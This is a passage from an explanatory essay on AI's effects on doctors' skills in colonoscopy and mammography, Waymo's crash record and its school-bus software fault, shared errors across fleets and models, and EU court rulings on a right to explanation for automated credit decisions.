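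A trial that ran only in the later period would have appeared to show a gain of 2.9 points from using AI (from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier colonoscopy trials may have overstated AI's benefit in this way, because doctors in the comparison groups had become used to working with it. The same may be true of MASAI, whose radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so those who read without AI had often used it in other sessions. One way to check would be to compare that group's results with the clinic's cancer detection rate before 2021.

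The fall in detection rates in Poland may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways. The centres that started with the highest rates also fell the most, which would happen if those rates had been partly due to luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

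It is also unclear how much harm the fall did. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it, too few to show a difference.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

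| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Neither group got significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in the odds of up to 24 per cent, so a smaller loss than the Polish one remains possible. The study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easier to overlook.

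Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have come to expect help and searched less actively on days without it. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, and it would end once they stopped using AI altogether. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which both teams cite, doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was marking polyps, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the riskiest arrangement is for doctors to keep switching between working with AI and without it.

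### Keeping the practice

There is still good reason to expect a slower loss of skill, because nobody can learn by trial and error without making an attempt. A doctor who decides that a stretch of bowel is clear, and then sees the program mark a polyp there, learns what she overlooked. If she waits for the marks instead, she has made no judgement for them to correct. She finds the polyp either way, so the detection rate with AI will not show the difference.

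The less experienced Norwegians had a higher rate after AI than at the start, but this does not necessarily mean they learned. Almost all of the gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Because those three performed so few, the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

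How much practice people lose also depends on what they delegate. MASAI's radiologists read 44 per cent fewer mammograms but may have seen cancers more often. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, nearly nine in ten of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, and in MASAI two radiologists read each mammogram with that score. If the proportion was the same in MASAI, the 338 cancers in the AI group received about 640 readings, compared with 524 for the 262 cancers in the control group. Most of the practice the radiologists lost was on healthy breasts. However, most of the cancers in the AI group came with a high score, so the radiologists had less practice at suspecting a cancer without a prompt.

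In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of how well doctors do with and without it. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in 47 per cent of their examinations after the tool arrived, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, working without it that often was not enough to prevent the decline. Practice might work better if doctors knew it was practice and heard afterwards what they had missed. For instance, they could search recorded examinations first and then turn on the program's marks.

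MASAI's radiologists did something similar in ordinary work by reading each mammogram before displaying the AI's marks, although they could already see its score. This takes little extra effort and means they still try to read the image themselves, but the trial did not measure whether it preserved their skill. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say that such prompts to think first might help, and call for trials to establish whether the loss of skill is real before anyone chooses a remedy.

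Separate checks would at least show a hospital whether it has a problem, provided it counts enough examinations. For a doctor whose detection rate is about 25 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two sets of n examinations is

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / n)

With 100 examinations in each set, the standard error of the difference in detection rates is 6.1 percentage points, as large as the whole fall in Poland. With 1,000 in each set, it is 1.9 points. A hospital would therefore have to combine the results of many doctors, and start recording them before it installs the AI.

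## Driverless cars and errors that every copy shares

The cars in a driverless fleet share their software, so they also share its faults and corrections. People learn to drive separately, just as a doctor who misses a polyp and then sees a program mark it learns something her colleagues don't. Most of the evidence about driverless fleets comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

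### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were involved in, regardless of fault, with the number average local drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
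|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, where average drivers would have had 58.

The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

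Waymo did this analysis itself, though it publishes the data for others to check. The best outside evidence is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco its crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and in Austin, where it had driven little, it was 4 per cent higher. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other driverless companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates.

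The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because that average includes the people on its roads who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive person choosing between a Waymo and her own car should expect a smaller advantage, and nobody has good mileage figures for drivers like her. Better cars explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

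The advantage also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries where average drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or opened an airbag, and finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

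### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives a national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of seeing no deaths at all would still be

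e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

So even a record with no deaths would be only fairly strong evidence, and a record with one or two would be very weak evidence. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, showing that reliably would take roughly 1.4 billion miles. These figures are rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out.

With such small numbers, the result can depend on which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in which, according to police, a car struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. One such case would change an expected total of three by a third. Waymo's cars probably also kill fewer people, but that is an inference from the fall in serious injuries in other crashes.

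### Driving past a school bus

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. Waymo built its cars to stop for these buses. The cars also had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, the two aims came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on with the stop arm still out. The feature already existed, but it had not caused this behaviour until it used the new predictions.

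Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month, after a media report of a car that pulled out of a side street and turned left around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car passing near children who were getting off the bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations. None of the cars hit anyone.

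It is hard to tell whether this was worse than human driving. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer claims that its cars do better than people around school buses. He says the cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, and neither number measures how often a driver who meets a stopped bus passes it.

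Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. A human driver in Austin who passes a school bus can get a $300 ticket and will probably stop next time, but the driver behind learns nothing from that ticket.

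### After the correction

The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January 2026. At least one of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and prompted a human assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, all driven by people, also passed the bus while it was stopped.

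On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the count covers about two months before the update and a much longer period after it. If, for example, the cars had passed ten buses in the two months before and 20 in the ten months after, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from five to two. NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging if true, though a car can pass a bus without being cited.

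Either way, the update did not end the problem, and an incomplete correction reaches every car just as a complete one does.

After one driverless car makes a mistake, its company can change how the whole fleet drives within a day, much faster than thousands of human drivers would change their habits. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that slowed for deep water on a 40-mile-an-hour road on 20 April, but didn't stop. That same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 of its vehicles from places and times with a high risk of such flooding. Waymo's staff did this by changing the maps and the rules about weather. The cars had not learned to recognise dangerous water, and staff were still working on a permanent remedy when Waymo filed the recall in May.

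### One error or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a certain error on a given day. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether the drivers are separate people or copies of one program. What differs is the spread around that average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1

If the error is fully shared, all 1,000 drivers make it on one day in 1,000 and nobody makes it on the others. The standard deviation is then

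1,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

| Errors | Expected per day | Standard deviation | Chance of a day with none | Chance of ten or more in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 37% | About 1 in 9 million |
| Fully shared | 1 | 32 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

Real cases lie between the two. Copies of a program encounter different roads and buses, so even a shared fault does not appear in every car at once. People can also make the same mistake, as the five drivers who passed the bus in Austin did. But in a large group, even a small correlation greatly increases the standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two drivers, it is already about 10.

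The spread does not matter to someone who can absorb any loss and cares only about the long-run total. If each error is a $500 dent, a taxi company loses an average of $500 a day in both cases. But the spread matters if the company has only $100,000, because a day with 1,000 dents costs $500,000. It also matters to a city if 1,000 stalled cars would block ambulances that could get past one.

Shared errors are also harder to find in a trial. Over 100 days, independent drivers would make about 100 errors, enough to estimate their error rate, while a fleet with the fully shared error would have a 90 per cent chance of making none. An update can also introduce a new fault, as happened with the school-bus fault. Waymo's crash figures combine many versions of its software, so they are good evidence of how well the company builds and checks its software but weaker evidence of how safe the next release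 will be. Installing a release on a few cars first limits the damage only if those cars meet the situation that exposes the fault, and a trial in July, for example, would involve few school buses.

Once someone has noticed a fault, shared software becomes an advantage because one correction can fix every car. Suppose again that each driver errs about once in 1,000 days, at different times, and that people stop after their first mistake. A thousand people will make 1,000 errors before all of them have learned. A fleet of 1,000 cars will make about one error a day until engineers correct the fault. Waymo took 56 days from the first known school-bus case to the end of the update, and at this assumed rate the fleet would make about 56 errors in that time. Sharing is an advantage only if the public can survive the early errors and the correction succeeds.

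### Many institutions, one model

Separate organisations can share errors too, if they buy the same model or train their own on the same data. In a 2021 paper, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this algorithmic monoculture. They modelled two firms hiring from the same pool, each of which ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. They proved that the two firms together can hire worse people by using the algorithm than by using their own evaluators, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator and each firm does best by choosing it whatever the other does. With independent evaluators, the second firm may spot a good candidate whom the first one missed, but if both firms use the algorithm, both make its mistake about that candidate. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

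For the people being judged, the difference can be much larger. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the share of good applicants whom all five refuse is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose all five switch to one model that wrongly refuses only 5 per cent. Each bank makes half as many mistakes, but one good applicant in 20 can't borrow from any of them. The contrast is exaggerated, because real banks already look at much the same credit history. Still, a bank that tests the model on its own applicants will see only the improvement.

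Using models from different companies gives less protection against shared errors than one might expect. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

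The questions may explain part of this. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and the few questions that strong models still miss may be unusually misleading or have an incorrect answer key. The models are also no longer the latest. But the results are a good reason not to treat a second model's agreement as an independent opinion. If a firm has one model check another's decisions, it should measure how often both fail on the same cases, including failures caused by shortcuts both learned in training.

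### Giving up on a machine after a mistake

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what people do after seeing an algorithm err. In some experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make these predictions and saw how far off it was. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or on a human's, in some cases their own. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. People also lost confidence faster in the model than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

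People don't dislike machines in general. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, in tasks where they had not seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst's team found, in a 2018 paper, that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

In the 2015 experiments, abandoning the model was a mistake. Its errors were ordinary misses in a task that nobody can do perfectly, and people who switched away from it could expect to earn less. Someone who refuses to ride in a Waymo after reading about one crash is probably making the same mistake, since Waymo's safety record already includes that crash and human drivers crash more often.

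But an error by one copy can be evidence about all the others. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new release has a fault that makes cars pass one stopped bus in 100, while a sound release passes one in 100,000. If a car passes the first bus that anyone checks, the chance that the release is faulty becomes

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.91

The same reasoning about a human driver would be a reason to take one person off the road, but here it is a reason to stop the release in every car. The conclusion depends on how many buses the cars had met, though. If they had stopped correctly for 9,999 of 10,000 buses, the one failure would be strong evidence against the fault, which should have caused about 100 failures. News reports usually give the failure without the number of successes, so readers cannot tell whether it is evidence for or against the fault.

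It also matters whether a competent person would have made the error. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In a statement that Blad quotes, Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If that is right, the crash is no reason to prefer a human driver, unless a careful one would already have been driving more slowly outside a school. NHTSA is investigating that, among other things. By contrast, few people would stop for a school bus and then drive off because their car seemed to be in the way, so a good general driving record gives little reassurance about that error.

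The sensible response to such a fault is usually to stop using the machine in the situation where it fails. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused. Its crash figures partly support the refusal. In Austin, its cars had 0.52 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers, so moving a million miles of trips to human drivers could be expected to add almost three such crashes. Most of those would be minor, however, while a car that passes a school bus could kill a child, and nobody outside Waymo could estimate how likely that was. Pausing for a few hours a day until the company had shown that the fix worked would have done little harm by comparison.

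## A refused phone contract and whether reasons are owed

A decision based on a credit score is harder to observe than a driverless car passing a school bus, because the person turned down usually sees only the refusal. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. Her attempt to find out why led to a 2025 judgment by the Court of Justice of the EU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on what people may ask about automated decisions.

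The agency told the woman, whom the judgment calls CK, that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. It claimed that a trade secret excused it from saying more. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this broke EU law. The agency still told CK nothing new, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When she challenged the city, a Vienna court found clear signs that the agency's account was false. The agency had sent her a score that showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refused phone contract showed the opposite.

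### What the company has to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that this includes a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and to challenge the result. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated.

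The company need not disclose its full algorithm. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a description of every step would satisfy the duty, because most people could not follow them. An expert for the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a year of other scores to compare with hers. The Court of Justice suggested a simpler explanation of how far different data would have changed her result.

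In this invented example, an agency calculates

score = 40 + 3 × (years at current address, up to 10) − 25 × (unpaid debts on file)

and the operator accepts anyone with at least 50 points. A customer with five years at her address and one debt on file scores 40 + 15 − 25 = 30. Without the debt she would score 55 and get the contract. With the debt and ten years at her address she would score only 45. The agency can therefore tell her that the debt made the difference, and that a longer stay at her address would not have been enough. If the debt is hers, she can pay it. If it belongs to someone with the same name, she can ask for a correction.

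A company can produce this kind of explanation by changing one input and running the model again, even if nobody can interpret the model's weights. But when a model uses dozens of inputs, many different changes might reverse a refusal, and the company could mention only the least embarrassing one.

The explanation CK received did not seem to match the decision. The court required a description of what the company "actually" did, which means the explanation must be faithful. If the Vienna court confirms that the two results differed, the agency must explain the difference.

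A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its general rule against access in such cases. This procedure also lets someone other than the company check its account, which a customer can rarely do alone. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the judgment, notes that the EU court only interprets the law, so the Vienna court still had to decide what CK would receive.

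### When a score counts as a decision

The right to an explanation applies only if the decision was automated. A credit agency might argue that it only supplies a score and its client makes the decision. The German agency SCHUFA made that argument after a lender refused a woman a loan, and the Court of Justice of the EU rejected it in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023).

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The court ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

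If the ruling had gone the other way, the customer might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency would not have owed her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how the agency calculated the score. The ruling also fits the idea that a person who always follows a machine's advice has in effect delegated the decision to it.

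It is less clear what counts as "strongly". A bank that follows the score 99 times in 100 may be copying it, or may have examined each application and agreed. Someone could tell which only by checking what the bank's staff do when the score is plainly wrong.

Article 22 prohibits decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

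### The law in late 2026

Article 22 still applies in its original form, but the EU is revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament agrees its own position.

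People obtain an explanation by asking for access to their data, and one change could affect these requests. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a request as excessive if it showed "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. A single request like CK's should not count as excessive, though a company might still use the rule to delay answering an awkward customer.

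Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them |
| Who must explain | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The organisation that used the system |
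| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The AI Act would help a customer whom a clerk refused on an AI system's advice. It might not have helped CK, because a simple formula written by people may not count as AI under the Act. The GDPR, by contrast, covers any automated processing.

The starting date of Article 86 is also uncertain. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of amendments on AI to 29 June 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendments move the start of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so lawyers could disagree about whether its start moves too. Until that is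 settled, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint.

### Whether a good record is enough

These laws assume that reasons are worth having, but a company might answer that its customers only need accurate decisions. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, offers some support for this. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

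1. Someone affected by a decision needs good grounds to trust it.
2. A reliable process provides such grounds, even if nobody knows how it works.
3. Tests and experience can show that a process is reliable.
4. Someone affected by a well-tested machine therefore needs no explanation.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended the second and third steps for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Karin Jongsma extended them to medical AI in 2021. Alex London compared such systems with medicines in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin to relieve pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, takes London's point to be that patients, doctors and researchers often don't fully understand common treatments.

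The last step goes further than Durán and Jongsma do. They think reliability can justify trusting a result, but that doctors still have to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

A record of accuracy also describes a group, while a refused customer wants to know about her own case. If a score is right for 950 of 1,000 applicants, the record doesn't show which 50 it got wrong. A customer who learns that the score counted someone else's debt can tell that she is one of them.

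A reliabilist can reply that this makes explanations useful rather than owed. On this view, an appeal is one more check that improves accuracy, and a second system could run that check without explaining anything. That works if the second system has better information. If it uses the same wrong file, it will probably repeat the mistake, and the customer may be the only one who knows the debt isn't hers.

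The comparison with medicines also depends on how a company measures reliability. A randomised drug trial follows patients who received the drug and patients who did not. A phone operator, like a bail judge, gets only selective feedback. It sees whether the customers it accepted pay their bills, but not whether those it refused would have, so its measure of reliability leaves out wrongful refusals.

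For a €10 contract, the operator could fill this gap cheaply by accepting 500 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, giving them no handset, and cutting off anyone who misses three payments. Even if none of them paid, it would lose at most 500 × 3 × €10 = €15,000 in fees. Its evidence would then be a little closer to that from a drug trial. But even excellent results would not have answered CK, because she could not have learned from average accuracy that the agency had apparently rated her in two contradictory ways.

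### Whether people explain any better

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that it is a double standard to demand more transparency of machines than of people. Vaassen illustrates the argument with a hiring committee. The committee might tell a rejected applicant that her references were unconvincing, but nobody expects it to explain what happened in its members' brains. If people's inner workings are as opaque as those of machines, and similar decision-makers should meet similar standards, then people are owed only a similarly brief reason for a machine's decision.

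The committee's reason describes what its members believed and wanted. Many philosophers deny that current algorithms have beliefs or goals. If they are right, a machine has no such reason to give.

Vaassen's account of explanation offers a way around this. On this account, a fact explains an outcome if changing that fact, while holding the other causes fixed, would change the outcome or its probability. Weak references therefore explain a rejection if better ones would have improved the applicant's chances. This holds whether a committee or a model made the decision, and whether or not anything inside the model corresponds neatly to "references".

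The Court of Justice asked for roughly this level of detail in the phone case. It did not require the agency to explain every step of its calculation, so Zerilli's argument is not an objection to the depth of explanation the court required. The law does apply a double standard to who has to explain. If a shop assistant had refused CK on a hunch, the GDPR would have given her the right to see the data the shop held about her, but not this right to an explanation.

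Equal treatment could mean asking for fewer reasons from the agency or more from the assistant. People readily give reasons for choices they never made, so a hunch followed by a confident explanation is a poor standard for automated decisions to copy. Zerilli's argument may therefore better support checking human decisions than leaving automated ones unexplained.

### Why a machine might owe more

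Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2021 that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. One argument for this is that people explain one another's behaviour through beliefs and aims, so if an assistant says "you have an unpaid bill", the customer can guess what else he considers relevant. She can also ask what would change his mind. She can do neither with a score, and a model may depend on something nobody would guess, such as the hospital an X-ray came from. A company therefore has to disclose more about a machine to give the customer the same understanding.

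But a person's reason can sound familiar and still be false, and it is harder to test than a model's. A language model can also answer questions about its decision, although its account of how it decided may be as inaccurate as the assistant's.

Talking to a person also gives the customer a chance to get a mistake corrected, even if the answers she gets aren't honest. She can produce a letter showing that the bill was her brother's, and the assistant can change the decision on the spot. Someone refused because of a score can often do nothing until the company corrects its file.

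This advantage depends on how the company organises its work. An assistant who isn't allowed to overrule the score can't help her either, while a program with authority to accept documents might. So the argument supports asking more of any decider that a customer can't question or persuade, which will usually be a machine. The argument fits the phone case well, because the agency's explanation had to replace a conversation that CK could not have with the operator's staff.

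Shared errors are another reason to expect more of a credit agency, but that reason would apply equally if its staff calculated every score by hand with the same formula.

### A correct refusal without a reason

Suppose that the refusal was right, because CK really would have missed her payments. A reliabilist would see nothing wrong with leaving it unexplained. Vaassen argues that secrecy can still harm her:

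1. People are autonomous if they can shape their lives by acting on their own plans and goals.
2. To do this, they need to know what influences the decisions that shape their lives.
3. An opaque system hides this from them.
4. Opacity can therefore reduce their autonomy, even when the decisions are accurate and fair.

Vaassen counts a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp what caused its results, so the same system can be clear to its engineers and opaque to a customer. He also thinks people need explanations in advance. A customer who learns that unpaid bills count against her can pay them before she applies, while one who isn't told may spend a year improving something that makes no difference. The argument applies to human decision-makers too, so it does not rely on a double standard.

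Kate Vredenburgh reached a similar conclusion in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people depend on institutions whose rules they did not choose. To look after their interests, they need to know those rules so they can plan ahead and hold the institutions to account afterwards.

One objection is that losing a €10 phone contract hardly stops anyone from shaping their life. Vaassen's own examples are jobs, college places and enormous insurance premiums. If CK could have gone to another operator, the argument would give her only a weak claim. Her claim is much stronger if the same score also affects whether she can borrow money or rent a flat. Its strength therefore depends on how widely companies use the score, which she may not be able to find out unless someone tells her.

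Another objection is that people can't change some of the facts that count against them. The data the expert listed in CK's case included date of birth and sex. Telling a customer that she would have passed if she were ten years older doesn't show her anything she can change.

It might still give her grounds for a complaint. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a distinction between recourse and appeal. A person seeking recourse accepts the decision and learns what she can change to get a better one, while a person making an appeal argues that the decision was wrong, perhaps because it relied on faulty data. A customer can't make herself older to get a phone, but she can ask a court whether the operator may use her age. Autonomy in Vaassen's sense mainly explains why people need recourse, while Vredenburgh's concern with accountability also covers appeals.

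An explanation does little to help someone whose appeal goes unanswered. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users whose posts or accounts had been moderated. Some platforms had no appeals process, and many of the 230 people who appealed reported difficulties, such as missing instructions or no reply. Those users may have been unusually dissatisfied, and losing a post differs from being refused a contract. But the GDPR doesn't specify how a company must review a contested decision, so a customer like CK could face the same problems.

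### Secrecy as a choice

These arguments apply even if some people can understand the machine. Vaassen notes that a system can be opaque because even experts can't follow it, because the people affected lack the training to follow it, or because an organisation doesn't tell them how it works. CK's difficulty was at least partly the last kind, since the agency said it was protecting a trade secret. SCHUFA had also refused to disclose which factors it used and how much each counted. A model that was easier to interpret would not have helped either woman if the agency still kept it secret.

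Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity. Companies usually defend it by citing trade secrets or warning that people will manipulate their scores. Both concerns can be genuine. A competitor could copy an expensive model, and a customer could register at a relative's address because addresses in that district score higher.

But customers may also respond to a disclosed rule in ways everyone should welcome. Cofone and Strandburg count behaviour as gaming only if it is socially undesirable and wins someone a result they don't deserve. Paying off a debt to get a better score is not gaming, and neither is avoiding an unjustified refusal. A company that hides the rule prevents these responses too.

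They compare companies that make such decisions with agents who are supposed to act for someone else, in this case the public, but who may put their own interests first. A simple calculation shows how those interests can differ. Suppose an operator earns €20 from each customer who pays and loses €100 on each one who does not. If p is the chance that an applicant won't pay, accepting them is profitable when

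20 × (1 − p) > 100 × p

or when p is below about 17 per cent. The operator therefore refuses a group in which one person in five would not pay, and turns away four good customers for every bad one. That may be a sensible business decision, but a customer who hears only that the score is "accurate" won't know that the operator chose to make this kind of mistake.

Cofone and Strandburg propose using error rates as a warning sign. If a system makes one kind of mistake far more often than the other, or performs much worse for some groups, the company would have to justify the difference or disclose more. It could publish the error rates without revealing its formula. They also argue that companies can usually disclose the main features of their training data and design without helping people game the system or harming innovation.

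The proposal needs data that an operator can get only by accepting some applicants it would normally refuse. Uneven errors can also have an innocent cause, such as limited records on young people, so Cofone and Strandburg would let companies rebut the suspicion.

Disclosure can also vary by audience. The public could see the error rates, a regulator could inspect the model, and the customer could learn what decided her case. The Court of Justice's rule on trade secrets works similarly, letting a regulator or court examine material that a competitor never sees.

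### Who has to put a mistake right

A customer may get a perfect explanation and still find nobody who will correct the decision. Suppose a shop reports a debt under her name by mistake, a credit agency lowers her score, and the phone operator refuses her a contract. The shop can say it refused nobody, the agency can say it used the data it had, and the operator can say it followed the score. Yet each can still answer for the part it controls.

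| Who | What it controls | What it can put right |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The record of the debt | The wrong name |
| The credit agency | Which data count and how much | The score, and the explanation of it |
| The phone operator | The lowest score it accepts and who reviews refusals | The refusal |

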